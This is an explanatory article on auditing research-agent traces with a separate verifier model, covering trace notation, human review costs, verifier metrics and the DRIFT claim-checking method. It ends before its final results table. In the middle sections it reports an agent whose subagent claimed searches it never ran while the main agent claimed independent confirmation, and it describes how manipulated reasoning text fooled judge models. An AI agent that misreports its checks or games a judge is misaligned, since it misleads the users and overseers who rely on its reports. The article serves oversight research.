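# Using a Separate Verifier Model to Audit the Search Traces of a Language Model Agent

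## Research agents, their traces, and the case for a second model

A research agent is a language model that answers a question by running searches, reading pages and writing an answer with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Anthropic all offer one, usually under a name like "Deep Research". The reader gets a few paragraphs or a long report. Each run also produces a record of the agent's reasoning, its queries, the results and the pages it opened, which researchers call a trace or a trajectory.

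A verifier is a second model, separate from the run it judges, that reads the question, the trace and the answer and returns a verdict on whether the answer deserves trust. Many papers call it a judge. The reason to use one is that a cited answer looks much the same whether the research behind it was careful or careless, and hardly anyone has time to read the trace.

### The loop, and how to write down a run

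Most research agents follow ReAct, a pattern introduced by Yao and colleagues in 2022, in which the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action. *LiteResearcher* (2026), a paper on training such agents, uses only two actions. "Search" takes a query and returns a ranked list of snippets with their addresses. "Browse" takes one of those addresses and returns a summary of the page that is tailored to the agent's query. After each response, the model reasons over the whole history and picks its next action, until it has enough information to write the answer. The agent in *OffSeeker* (2026) has four tools (web search, page visits, Wikipedia search and code execution). Its reasoning, tool calls and tool responses each have their own tag, so a program can easily split a finished run into these parts.

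Commercial systems often split the work among several models. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans, starts subagents to search in parallel, and uses their findings to decide whether to search further. The trace of such a run branches, but each branch has the same form.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of how well language models judge research agents, gives a compact notation. A run is

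$$\xi = (q, \tau, y),$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tau$ the trace and $y$ the final answer. The trace is a sequence of triples,

$$\tau = \big((r_1, c_1, s_1), \ldots, (r_T, c_T, s_T)\big),$$

with $r_t$ the reasoning at step $t$, $c_t$ the tool call (which tool, with what arguments) and $s_t$ the tool's response. The split matters for checking. The agent itself writes $r_t$ and $c_t$, while $s_t$ comes back from a tool, so a verifier can hold the agent's statements against the material it actually received.

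Here is an invented run. The question is: in which year did the company's first plant abroad begin production?

| Step | Reasoning | Tool call | Tool response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the company's first plant outside its home country. | Search: company, first plant abroad | A list of results with a trade blog at the top |
| 2 | The blog covers this plant. | Open the trade blog | "The company's first foreign plant opened in 2014." |
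| 3 | Look for a second source. | Search: company report, foreign plant, production | A snippet of the company's own report: building began in 2014, production in 2016 |
| 4 | Both sources mention 2014, so the answer is 2014. | None | None |
| 5 | (final answer) | None | "The plant began production in 2014", with a citation to the blog |

The right answer is 2016. In the notation, steps 1 to 4 make up $\tau$, with an empty call and response at step 4, and step 5 is $y$. The agent saw the correct year at step 3 but never opened the company's report, and then settled on 2014 because that year appeared twice. The blog could still be correct, since "opened" can refer to a ground-breaking or a ceremony.

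Real agents often go wrong at this point. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs from two agent frameworks and three models, cut each run into spans (stretches of consecutive steps that serve one local goal) and had experts mark the spans with harmful errors. Only 2.9% of the retrieval spans contained one, compared with 60.5% of the spans in which the agent decided between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote up its answer. Some of that gap comes from how the study defined an error. A span had to introduce or carry forward a bad judgement that affected the answer, which searching rarely does on its own, so a failed search or a tentative guess did not count.

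### Why people cannot read them all

A reader can spot the problem in the five steps above within a minute, but real traces are far longer. They commonly run to dozens of steps, and in some systems to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

Several groups have paid people to read traces, so there are fair estimates of the time and money this takes. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) needed about 20 minutes per trace for one set of tasks and 30 minutes for another that involved code, and they only had to review errors that a model had already flagged. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 148 traces with errors marked by hand. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that each of these traces took a first annotator 35 minutes, followed by four rounds of verification at 20 minutes each. The total is 115 minutes, or about $38 at an assumed wage of $20 an hour,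 which looks low for people with expertise in software engineering and log debugging. For their larger collection, Wang and colleagues had seven experts spend over 300 hours each, or at least 45 minutes per trace, again after models had proposed candidate errors.

Having people read every trace is impractical for a large service. At half an hour per trace, a product that answers 10,000 questions a day would need 5,000 hours of reading daily, or more than 600 people working eight-hour shifts.

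If *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) is right, much of that time probably goes into tracing evidence rather than reading. An agent writes a fluent report in minutes, but a careful reader must then work out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored, and where the evidence conflicts.

Even human readers often disagree about where a run went wrong. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 graduate students in computer science looked for the step at which a failed run first went wrong. When two of them had read the same run, they named the same step in 40.3% of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, had two research staff list the mistakes in failed runs, and on average 63% of one annotator's list overlapped with the other's. Agreement can be much higher when people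 know what to look for. The two annotators of *Time to REFLECT*, who confirmed errors that an editing model had put into a trace at known places, reached a kappa of 0.86 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). In use, a verifier has to find unknown errors in long traces, which is a different task from confirming known ones.

So the argument for a second model is mostly that it saves human labour. A model can read every trace, at any hour, for the price of the tokens. Developers also hope that checking an answer is easier than producing it. How well the model reads traces has to be tested, and the human disagreement described above makes that hard to measure.

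### Checking the answer and checking the work

An outcome check judges the final answer or report only. A process check judges the steps that led to it.

An outcome check is easy on a benchmark because the testers have the right answer. If the agent answers "2014" and the correct answer is "2016", the run fails. A user doesn't have the right answer, so an outcome check on the plant question can use only the agent's answer and its citation. The verifier opens the cited blog, finds that the plant "opened in 2014", and may well pass the claim as supported. In a process check, the verifier also reads step 3 of the trace, where the company's own report conflicts with the answer.

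*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, makes the same distinction. It scores the research process separately because scores for a report's quality and factual accuracy do not directly evaluate the research behind it. It also scores whether the report reflects what the agent found during that research. The plant run would do badly on this last measure, because the 2016 date appeared in the trace at step 3 but not in the answer.

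An outcome check can also pass a run that a process check should fail. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent had to find the title of a history essay from 2008. One of the clues was that its author later gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad in 2018 and 2019. A subagent claimed that it had searched comprehensively and that the historian Alexis Peri matched, with seven talks, but the trace shows that it made no tool calls. The main agent repeated the claim, added that it had independently confirmed the other clues, and gave the correct title. This does no harm to a reader who wants only the title, but it misleads one who relies on the stated verification. An agent that reports checks it never made will also sooner or later do so for a wrong answer.

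Such cases are common. In that collection, 36.9% of the runs with a correct final answer contained at least one harmful error span, compared with 97.3% of the runs that failed. The second figure is perhaps slightly too high, because the annotators could see the right answer while they worked, which may have made errors in failed runs easier to find.

A process check cannot simply compare a trace with a reference solution because, as Anthropic points out, agents that start from the same place can take quite different but equally valid routes. One run might use three sources and another ten. Anthropic instead evaluates whether the agent reached the right outcome by a reasonable process, which leaves the evaluator to decide what counts as reasonable.

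### Misses, false alarms, precision and recall

A verifier can fail in two ways. A miss is a wrong answer or faulty trace that it accepts. A false alarm is a right answer or sound trace that it rejects. Suppose a verifier judges 100 answers, of which 40 are wrong:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30 | 10 (misses) | 40 |
| Right answers | 12 (false alarms) | 48 | 60 |
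| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Precision is the share of rejected runs that were wrong, here 30 of 42, or 71%. Recall is the share of wrong runs that the verifier rejected, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Papers often combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 73% here. With the verifier, 10 of the 58 answers the user receives are wrong, or about 17%, down from 40% without it.

Wan and colleagues also count the rejection of a wrong answer as a "true positive". Some other work counts acceptance as the positive case, which changes what the figures mean, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses. Their results show why precision and recall need to be read together. A stripped-down version of their verifier had a precision of 100% but a recall of 14.3%, meaning that every answer it rejected was wrong, but it let through six out of seven wrong answers.

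Precision also depends on how often the agent is wrong. The verifier in the table rejects three quarters of wrong answers and one fifth of right ones. With a better agent that is wrong only 10% of the time, the same verifier would reject 75 wrong answers and 180 right ones out of 1,000 runs, so its precision would drop to 29%. Precision figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if their agents fail about equally often.

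A verifier's precision depends on whether "wrong" refers to a run's process or its final answer. The percentages from Wang and colleagues imply that roughly half of their 2,790 runs ended in a right answer. A flawless process check would reject exactly the 1,890 runs in which the experts found an error. Scored against the final answers, it would have a recall of 97% but a precision of only about 73%, because some 500 of the runs it rejected had reached the right answer. Those rejections would count as false alarms even though the process in each run was flawed. A study that reports a verifier's precision therefore has to state which standard it used.

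### Origins

Checking text claim by claim is older than research agents. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) split biographies written by language models into single-fact statements and computed the share that Wikipedia supported. In SAFE (Wei, Yang et al., 2024), a language model searches Google for each statement and decides whether the results support it. Both methods examine finished text, so they are outcome checks, though much more detailed than a single grade.

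Process checks come from work on mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the individual steps of model-written solutions, and trained a grading model on those labels. This model picked out correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final answers alone. *GroundEval* (2026) takes from that paper the lesson that supervising only outcomes can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. It also warns that a model's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how it reached its answer, so it scores only what an outsider can observe, such as tool calls and their results.

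AI safety researchers separately developed the idea of using one model to help people supervise another. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two models debate a question in front of a human judge. In 2022 Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found more flaws in the summaries. Both groups worried that models would produce work too long or too difficult for people to check unaided. Traces of several million tokens fit that description, at least in length.

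### A second model in a product

Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, has a feature called Critique. OpenAI's GPT writes the report, and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before the user sees it. According to Microsoft's help page, Critique is available only to members of Frontier, the company's early-access program. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, says the reviewer checks whether the sources are reputable and suit the subject, whether the report covers the request, and whether every key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source. The reviewer then produces an improved version of the report.

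That makes it closer to an editor than to a verifier in the sense used here, since it rewrites the report and gives the user no verdict. Microsoft's description also mentions the report and its sources but not the trace. On the plant question, a reviewer that prefers reputable sources might well object to a trade blog. But if it sees only the draft, it does not see the snippet that mentions 2016, because the agent left that out.

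Giving the reviewer the full trace would fix this case but leave another unsolved. Rasheed and colleagues argue that reviewing agents that share the writer's evidence tend to confirm that the report is consistent with that evidence, and so overlook errors made earlier in the process. Their position paper does not measure this effect, but a variation on the plant run illustrates it. If step 3 were deleted, the agent would read the blog and answer 2014. The trace would be consistent throughout, but the answer would still be wrong. To catch the error, a verifier would have to distinguish "opened" from "began production" or run its own search.

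## What the trace records and what the verifier is shown

A verifier can check an answer only against the material it receives, which is often less than the agent saw. Logs are incomplete, long traces have to be shortened, and a subagent's work may reach the verifier as a single line. These omissions determine which errors the verifier can still find.

### What each item can show

A query shows what the agent was looking for and when. In the plant run, the word "production" first appears in the query at step 3, so the agent read the trade blog before it had searched for a production date. Queries can also reveal a one-sided search, for instance if every query after a certain point names the agent's favourite candidate. They are poor evidence that something does not exist. If an agent reports "no source gives this figure" after two narrow queries, it has shown only that those two queries did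 not find one.

The ranked results show which sources the agent could have opened and which it passed over. Each result includes a snippet, a line or two of text selected by the search tool. A snippet can prove that the agent was shown a fact, as with the 2016 date at step 3. It is weaker evidence that the fact is true, because the surrounding text is missing and the sentence might concern a different plant. The verifier can fairly object that the agent never opened the company's report, but it can't determine the date from the snippet alone.

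An opened page is stronger evidence because it shows that the agent had the passage it cites, though not that the passage is true. The page also adds outside text to the verifier's input, and some of that text may be instructions aimed at a language model. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) told their verifiers to treat everything in a trace as untrusted evidence and never to obey instructions in it.

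Tool errors are easy to overlook, but they can be evidence that a claim is unsupported. If a page timed out and never loaded, a citation to it rests on a snippet or on the model's memory. Missing tool calls can be evidence of the same problem. The subagent that claimed to have searched comprehensively for the historian's talks had made no calls, which the verifier can see only if the log is complete. Some tools return an empty list when they fail, so a failed search looks the same as one that found nothing.

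A citation links a claim to an address. The verifier can check whether the agent opened that address and whether the text there supports the claim. Most citations point to a whole page, so the verifier first has to find the relevant passage.

### What the log leaves out, and why to save the page

The trace often lacks the page text that the tool fetched, because a browsing tool like the one in *LiteResearcher* passes on only a summary. Suppose such a summary had changed the blog's "opened in 2014" to "began production in 2014". The agent would have copied the summary correctly, the trace would support the claim, and the verifier could not find the mistake without the original page.

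The log has at most an address and a snippet for results that the agent never opened. Many logs also lack the time of retrieval. This matters for prices, office-holders, sports records and other facts that change, because a correctly researched answer can be out of date within days.

These gaps are the reason to save a copy of each page. Suppose the trade blog corrects the date in its article to 2016 a week after the run. A verifier that opens the live page would conclude that the agent had misread or invented the date it reported. A page that gave no date during the run may also have gained one since, and the verifier would then pass a claim that had no support when the agent made it. Some sites also show agents different text from what other visitors see. With a dated copy, the verifier can judge whether the agent reported the page correctly, and use the live web separately to judge whether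 the claim is true today.

Some designs save part of this. Rasheed and colleagues propose source records that each contain an address, an excerpt and a timestamp. The research agent in *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) stores a record for every finding, containing a verbatim quotation, a short summary, the requirement that the finding addresses, the page's address and the search task that led to it. No model rewrites these records once they are stored, so a verifier can compare the final report with the original wording.

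The *VeriTrace* record has no field for the time of retrieval, and its quotation contains only the part of the page that a reading model extracted. A verifier needs the full page to check whether the next paragraph contradicted the quotation.

### Fitting a long run into the verifier's input

A log that kept everything would be too long to read. The runs that Wan and colleagues collected on 90 tasks averaged 33.3 steps and 8.2 million tokens, more than any language model could take in at once. The largest run had 60 million tokens. The averages work out to nearly 250,000 tokens per step, far more than an agent writes in one, so most of the tokens must be tool output or text that the log repeats from step to step.

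DeepVerifier, the verifier Wan and colleagues built, starts by summarising the agent's run. For each step, the summary lists the source the agent visited and the facts, numbers and quotations it found there. Its instructions are to describe these findings, not interpret them. The later checks use the summary instead of the full trace.

A summary of this kind works if it keeps the right details, which for step 3 of the plant run are both dates and the words "building" and "production". A summary that reads "company report also mentions 2014" would repeat the agent's mistake and omit the evidence the verifier needs to catch it. Linking each line of the summary to the full text of its step helps the verifier check claims that depend on exact wording.

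Another remedy is to divide the trace into spans, as Wang and colleagues did for their annotators, so that the verifier reads the full text of one span at a time. In the plant run, steps 1 and 2 could form one span, step 3 another, and steps 4 and 5 the last. But an error and the evidence against it often lie in different spans. The claim that both sources mention 2014 appears in the last span, and nothing there contradicts it. To see the problem, the verifier also needs step 3, in full or in a good summary, so spans and summaries work best together.

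### A graph from sources to claims

Rasheed and colleagues want agents to record the links between sources and claims as they work, because an ordinary log only lists actions and results. They point to a documented run of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated research system, which was asked to reduce the computing cost of training a neural network without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate but needed 23% more computing operations and 18% more time, yet the manuscript presented it as an improvement in efficiency. Independent evaluators spent hours working through code and logs to establish what had happened. The record already contained the figures that exposed the error, so in this case a graph of those links would mainly have saved the evaluators effort.

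The proposed graph has nodes for sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link has a type (supports, contradicts, refines, or is a prerequisite for), and a "supports" link also has a strength between 0 and 1. A verifier can follow the links from any claim back to the sources. Rasheed and colleagues define four measures on this graph.

Provenance coverage is the share of claims that have a complete path back to a source. With $C$ the set of claims and $\pi(c)$ the path behind claim $c$,

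$$PCov = \frac{|\{c \in C : \pi(c) \text{ is complete}\}|}{|C|}.$$

Provenance soundness is the share of citations in which the source really supports the claim. Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all pairs of a claim and a source it cites, $v(c,s)$ is the strength of support, and $\tau$ is a threshold that depends on the field:

$$PSnd = \frac{|\{(c,s) \in \mathcal{P} : v(c,s) > \tau\}|}{|\mathcal{P}|}.$$

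Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports. If $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of actual conflicts and $\mathcal{D}$ the subset that the agent discloses, then

$$CTran = \frac{|\mathcal{D}|}{|\mathcal{K}|}.$$

Audit effort is the average time, in minutes, that an expert needs to verify a claim with the graph and the cited sources at hand. For a sample of $n$ claims with times $T_1, \ldots, T_n$,

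$$AEff = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i.$$

A program can estimate audit effort without a human study by counting the steps and sources in each path.

The plant answer shows why one measure is not enough. Its one claim has a complete path to the blog, so coverage is 1. Soundness depends on how strongly "opened in 2014" supports "began production in 2014", and the claim would pass under a lenient threshold. Contradiction transparency is 0, because the agent saw two sources that disagree but mentioned neither the disagreement nor the second source to the reader.

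The proposal includes no experiments, and contradiction transparency looks like the hardest of the four to compute. Its denominator requires someone to find every conflict among the sources. Only pages that the agent retrieved count, so an agent that never retrieves a dissenting source has nothing to disclose.

If the agent draws the graph, the links are its own account of its evidence, and an agent that left the 2016 snippet out of its answer may well leave it out of the graph too. A verifier can use such a graph as an index, but it still needs the underlying pages.

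### Do verdicts survive when steps are hidden?

Sheshanarayana and Goli measured how hiding part of a run affects a verifier's verdict. They took 2,203 finished runs from four benchmarks for tool-using agents and prepared several versions of each. One version was the full trace. In others, a marker replaced some of the steps, and each of these had a counterpart with those same steps restored. The run, the correct verdict and the verifier stayed the same, so any change in the verifier's verdict had to come from what it was shown or from its own inconsistency.

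Steps were hidden from the verifiers in three ways that imitate real systems. Several tool calls could appear as one larger action, a block of work could appear as a subagent's job, or the earlier history could be cut, leaving only the most recent steps. Seven language models acted as verifiers, and each followed four procedures.

Of the verdicts that were correct on the full trace, 31.0% were lost when tool calls were merged into one action, 30.9% when the work sat behind a subagent, and 20.3% when the early history was cut. A lost verdict is one that became wrong or that the verifier no longer gave. The balance between these two outcomes depended heavily on the procedure, as the results for merged tool calls show:

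| Procedure | Became wrong | No usable verdict | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge directly, in one pass | 15.8% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| First decide whether the evidence is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% | 34.5% |
| May ask to see one hidden part | 17.5% | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Audit an earlier verdict against the same evidence | 9.4% | 39.9% | 49.3% |

The direct verifier loses the fewest correct verdicts, but nearly all of those it loses become wrong verdicts, whereas most of those lost by the auditing procedure become "not enough evidence". For someone relying on the result, that is usually better than a confident mistake. The totals are not quite comparable, since each procedure starts from its own set of correct verdicts.

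Hiding steps from the verifier produces misses far more often than false alarms, and this imbalance is more worrying than the number of errors. On the two benchmarks with a clear pass or fail, the direct verifier accepted 41.3% of the faulty runs that it had correctly rejected when it saw everything. It rejected only 6.6% of the sound runs it had correctly accepted. It evidently still drew conclusions from missing segments, although its instructions were not to infer anything good or bad from them.

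Restoring the steps brought back 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a smaller test on two benchmarks with two of the models, restoring the exact steps recovered 74% to 82% of the losses, while listing only the actions and tools, without their contents, recovered 34% to 54%. Asking the verifier again with the same evidence recovered 23% to 33%, so the verifier's inconsistency caused part of the original loss.

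Letting the verifier request hidden steps did not solve the problem. It requested them in only 37.4% of the cases where something was hidden, and often gave a wrong verdict without seeing them.

These findings have two limits when applied to research agents. First, about two thirds of the cases come from safety benchmarks, such as tests of resistance to planted instructions, where a single hidden action can decide the verdict. Second, the version with the early history cut replaces those steps with only a marker, so it does not test a written summary like DeepVerifier's. The weak recovery from a bare list of actions suggests that such a summary needs the facts and quotations as well as the order of events.

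### Should the verifier read the agent's reasoning?

Reasoning text is the most disputed item in the trace. In its favour, it can show where the agent settled on an answer, as at step 4 of the plant run. Without that step, a verifier would see only a search followed by a wrong answer, and would have to guess whether the agent overlooked the 2016 date or had a reason to reject it.

There is experimental evidence that an agent's written reasoning affects what it does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave two small models a file-handling task in pairs of versions that differed only in whether a certain file was locked. With their own reasoning, the models never moved the locked file. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, one model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and the other in 41 of 104. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the models'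 behavior in at most two pairs.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) has a similar result for 396 cases in which the reasoning came from a different decision. When nearly all of that reasoning was in place, the agent's preferred action followed it in 68.9% of the cases.

A verifier should not rely too heavily on a single sentence, though. *Computation, Not Memory* reports that editing only the explicit statements about the lock changed the action in just one pair. The commitment seems to be spread over the whole passage.

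A model's reasoning can also disagree with its final answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), a model came under adversarial pressure to abandon correct answers. In about half of the cases where it first gave way, its reasoning had still reached the correct answer. A verifier that reads both could catch this mismatch, which an outcome check would miss. But the result also supports the warning in *GroundEval* that written reasoning can be unfaithful. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) also reports a decline in monitorability, which is how much an overseer can learn from a model's reasoning text.

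Reasoning that looks sound is also weak evidence by itself that an answer is correct. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found that 67.1% of the failed solutions to its math problems contained no false equation. Many of them carried out the wrong plan correctly. A research trace can fail in the same way if each sentence follows from the last but the whole argument relies on a page about a different plant.

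The effect on the verifier is a separate problem. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had ten models judge short answers, once with only the answer and once with the reasoning as well. The table covers 500 factual questions, of which the answering model got only 23.2% right. The paper gives errors as a share of all answers, and the table converts them to shares of the wrong and the right answers:

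| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer only | Wrong answers accepted: with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weaker judges accepted nearly every answer once they were shown an argument for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much better at spotting wrong answers, but it also rejected almost half of the right ones, perhaps because the reasoning expressed so much doubt. When the reasoning came from the more capable DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge, including the strong ones, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

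Tu and colleagues also inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, and nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer. Evidently the judges respond to how smoothly an argument reads as well as to whether it is right. Unlike a verifier with a full trace, however, they had no search results to compare with the reasoning.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes closer to that situation. The researchers took 800 runs of agents carrying out tasks on websites and changed only the reasoning text. The judge could still see the evidence of failure in the actions and the pages. In one run, the agent had picked the wrong check-in date for a hotel. A judge failed the original run for this reason but passed it after the reasoning changed.

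Two of the nine judges accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed runs when the altered reasoning made false statements about progress. Changing only the tone added 5 to 10 points. The judges saw screenshots, but misreading images probably doesn't explain the whole increase. For GPT-4o, the increase fell from 27.3 points to 17.5 when written descriptions replaced the screenshots. The problem therefore probably carries over to research traces, which are mostly text.

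Explicitly warning the judges not to trust the reasoning helped only partly, reducing the increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Removing the reasoning prevents it from misleading the judges, but it also lowered the share of successful runs they recognised by up to 13 points. They seem to need the reasoning to understand what some of the actions were for.

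A verifier probably should see the agent's reasoning, but not treat it as evidence about the world. A statement such as "both sources give 2014" is a claim to check against the tool responses, just like a sentence in the final answer. One sensible arrangement is for the verifier to first judge the answer from the queries, results and pages alone, then read the reasoning to find where the run went wrong. If reading the reasoning changes a rejection to an acceptance, the verifier should have to name the tool response that justifies the change.

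## Checking the agent's claims against its own trace

A verifier can check a statement such as "both sources mention 2014" without searching, because the tool responses are already in the trace. It only has to find the right ones and compare them with the statement. The number of claims makes this difficult. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two people audited 20 runs that contained about 286 claims each. Many claims in such runs are guesses that the agent later drops, and a verifier that objected to every unproven guess would reject every run.

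According to Wang and colleagues, a model that is given the whole trace and asked to find the errors may mistake harmless exploration for an error, focus too much on the final answer, or overlook an early claim that everything later depends on. Their method, DRIFT, first lists the claims the answer depends on, then checks them. It is a series of prompts to a language model, and its only inputs are the question and the text of the spans in order.

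### The claim ledger

DRIFT's first stage, the Claim Keeper, reads the whole trace and writes a ledger. Each entry has six fields:

$$c_k = (a_k, i_k, b_k, U_k, \tau_k, \sigma_k).$$

Here $a_k$ is the text of the claim, $i_k$ the span where the agent introduces it, $b_k$ the span where it first matters to later work, and $U_k$ the set of later spans that use it. The last two fields are the claim's type, $\tau_k$, and its status, $\sigma_k$.

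The agent's claims fall into six types. Entity claims are about which person, company or plant the question refers to, and constraint claims are about whether a condition in the question holds. Evidence claims are about what a source means. Retrieval claims are about whether the search was thorough enough, compute claims are about calculations, and process claims are about whether a tool worked as the agent assumed.

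A claim's status is exploratory, tentative, consequential or finalized, depending on how committed the agent is to it. A name or date in a search query is only exploratory. The claim becomes consequential when the agent relies on it as settled, and finalized when it goes into the answer. The prompt specifies three to five claims per run, so the ledger leaves out nearly everything the agent wrote.

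For the plant run, treat each of the five steps as its own span. The entry for "2014" would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The company's first plant abroad began production in 2014 |
| Span that introduces it | Step 4 |
| Span where it first matters | Step 4 |
| Later uses | Step 5 |
| Type | Evidence |
| Status | Finalized |

The year 2014 appears in the trace at step 2, but only in the text of the blog. The agent doesn't assert it until step 4. Even if the query at step 3 had included "2014", that wouldn't count as a commitment, because an agent can search for something it doesn't yet believe.

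### Support status

The second stage, the Support Seeker, compares each consequential claim with the evidence in the trace and assigns one of four statuses. The right-hand column shows what would lead to each status for the claim that production began in 2014.

| Support status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The trace explicitly establishes the link the claim needs | A page reads "production began in 2014" |
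| Weak | There is related evidence, but the decisive link is implied, partial, unchecked or only in a snippet | The only evidence is the blog's "opened in 2014" |
| Missing | Nothing in the trace establishes the claim | The blog failed to load and no snippet gives a date |
| Conflicting | Evidence in the trace contradicts the claim | The company's snippet puts production in 2016 |

The actual run gets "conflicting" because of the snippet at step 3. Without step 3 it should get "weak", as long as the model distinguishes a plant's opening from the start of production, which can come later.

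*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested a task similar to assigning these statuses, using 2,335 claims from three fact-checking collections with the evidence for each claim already attached. The agent chose the right relation between claim and evidence for 67.6% of the claims, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It did better at simply flagging claims that lacked clear support. It flagged 1,270 (89%) of the 1,435 claims whose evidence was contradictory, mixed or missing, but it also wrongly flagged 295 (about a third) of the 900 claims that the evidence did support.

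Zhan and colleagues built a claim checker that labels each claim either "supported" or "unsupported". They merged "refuted" with "not enough information" because earlier work had found that distinction highly subjective. The checker was right on 95.2% of claims from FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia content, and on 87.3% from a scientific collection. Chen's test material was different, so the number of labels can't explain the whole gap between the two sets of results. Still, a verifier's judgement that a claim lacks support probably deserves more trust than its choice between "missing" and "conflicting".

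### Separating a harmful commitment from exploration

A poorly supported claim may still be harmless. For example, the agent may have dropped it two steps later, or the fault may be no worse than an incomplete citation. DRIFT therefore sends each claim with weak, missing or conflicting support to one or more of six specialist auditors, each a separate prompt for one claim type. The Support Seeker is designed to send on too many claims, and the specialists clear the harmless ones.

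A specialist reads the claim, its support record and the relevant spans. It can return four verdicts:

- the trace does support the claim after all;
- the support is insufficient, but the weakness did no harm;
- the agent committed to the claim without adequate support, and this affected the outcome;
- the evidence in the trace contradicts the claim.

The specialist also identifies the span responsible and recommends whether to keep it on the list of suspected errors, drop it, or attribute the error to another span.

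The last stage, the Dependency Tracer, combines these results. By default, it keeps the spans already under suspicion. It removes a span if a specialist has cleared the claim or the span contains only searching. It rarely adds a span, and only when a specialist has high confidence and the agent explicitly commits to something in that span. It outputs the first error span, the spans that carry the error forward, and the spans that DRIFT has cleared.

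On the plant run, the specialist for evidence claims should return "contradicts" and identify step 4. The tracer then marks step 4 as the first error and step 5 as its continuation, and finds no error in steps 1 to 3. If the agent had instead written "perhaps 2014, but the report mentions 2016" at step 4 and then opened the report, the same wrong date would be ordinary exploration.

A case from Wang and colleagues shows why the tracing matters. The agent was asked for the total points scored in a snooker match, which it had to identify from clues about the players' breaks, the referee and the year the losing player turned professional. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final between Zhao Xintong and Luca Brecel before checking the clues. It later used the year Zhao turned professional to satisfy the clue about the loser, although Zhao had won.

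Most of the simpler auditors marked only that contradiction, in span 7. The experts also marked span 1, where the agent first settled on this match, span 3, where it called the match a strong candidate, and span 8, where it finished on the same path. DRIFT marked exactly these four spans when it ran on Claude or DeepSeek. It did not mark the spans where the agent looked up frame scores and searched for the referee, since this work was wasted but did not introduce a false claim.

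*LEDGER* (2026) describes a related tool for human reviewers. It runs beside a live agent session and builds a graph that lets a reviewer trace a final claim back to the actions, files and checks behind it.

### TELBench

Wang and colleagues tested DRIFT on the 2,790 annotated runs described earlier. In these runs, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted the same 465 questions, drawn from three public benchmarks, in each of two agent frameworks. The researchers started a new span whenever the agent changed its search target, its set of candidates, the period it was looking at, or the condition it was checking. Retries and reworded queries stayed in the same span.

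Two models from different families then proposed error spans for each run, and two of the seven experts confirmed, changed or added to them. Only uncorrected bad judgements that affected the answer count as errors.

By this standard, 67.7% of all runs contained at least one error span. Among successful runs, the share was 36.9%, as mentioned earlier. Errors were sparse even in failed runs, where the experts marked 17.4% of spans as errors, compared with 6.3% in successful runs.

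Gaps in the evidence were the most common kind of error, but runs that contained one failed less often than runs in which the agent skipped a check, searched among the wrong candidates, fixated on an early idea, or misread a condition in the question. A verifier that gives every unsupported claim equal weight will therefore devote much of its checking to less harmful errors.

The TELBench test has 1,000 cases taken from the 1,890 runs with errors. The researchers kept runs with clear span boundaries, enough harmless activity to act as a distraction, and errors that a reader could verify from the trace. They rated 600 cases easy and 400 hard, and the average case has about 12 spans. The agents made all the errors themselves, unlike the faults planted for *Time to REFLECT*.

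TELBench includes only runs that contain an error and leaves out the nearly one third of the original runs that had none. The scores below therefore measure how well an auditor finds errors in flawed runs, but not how often DRIFT would reject a clean one.

### DRIFT's results

Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with a single plain prompt and with two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which they adapted to the task. Each cell in the table has two percentages. The first is F1, calculated over spans instead of whole runs. The second is first-error accuracy, the share of runs in which the auditor correctly identified the earliest error span.

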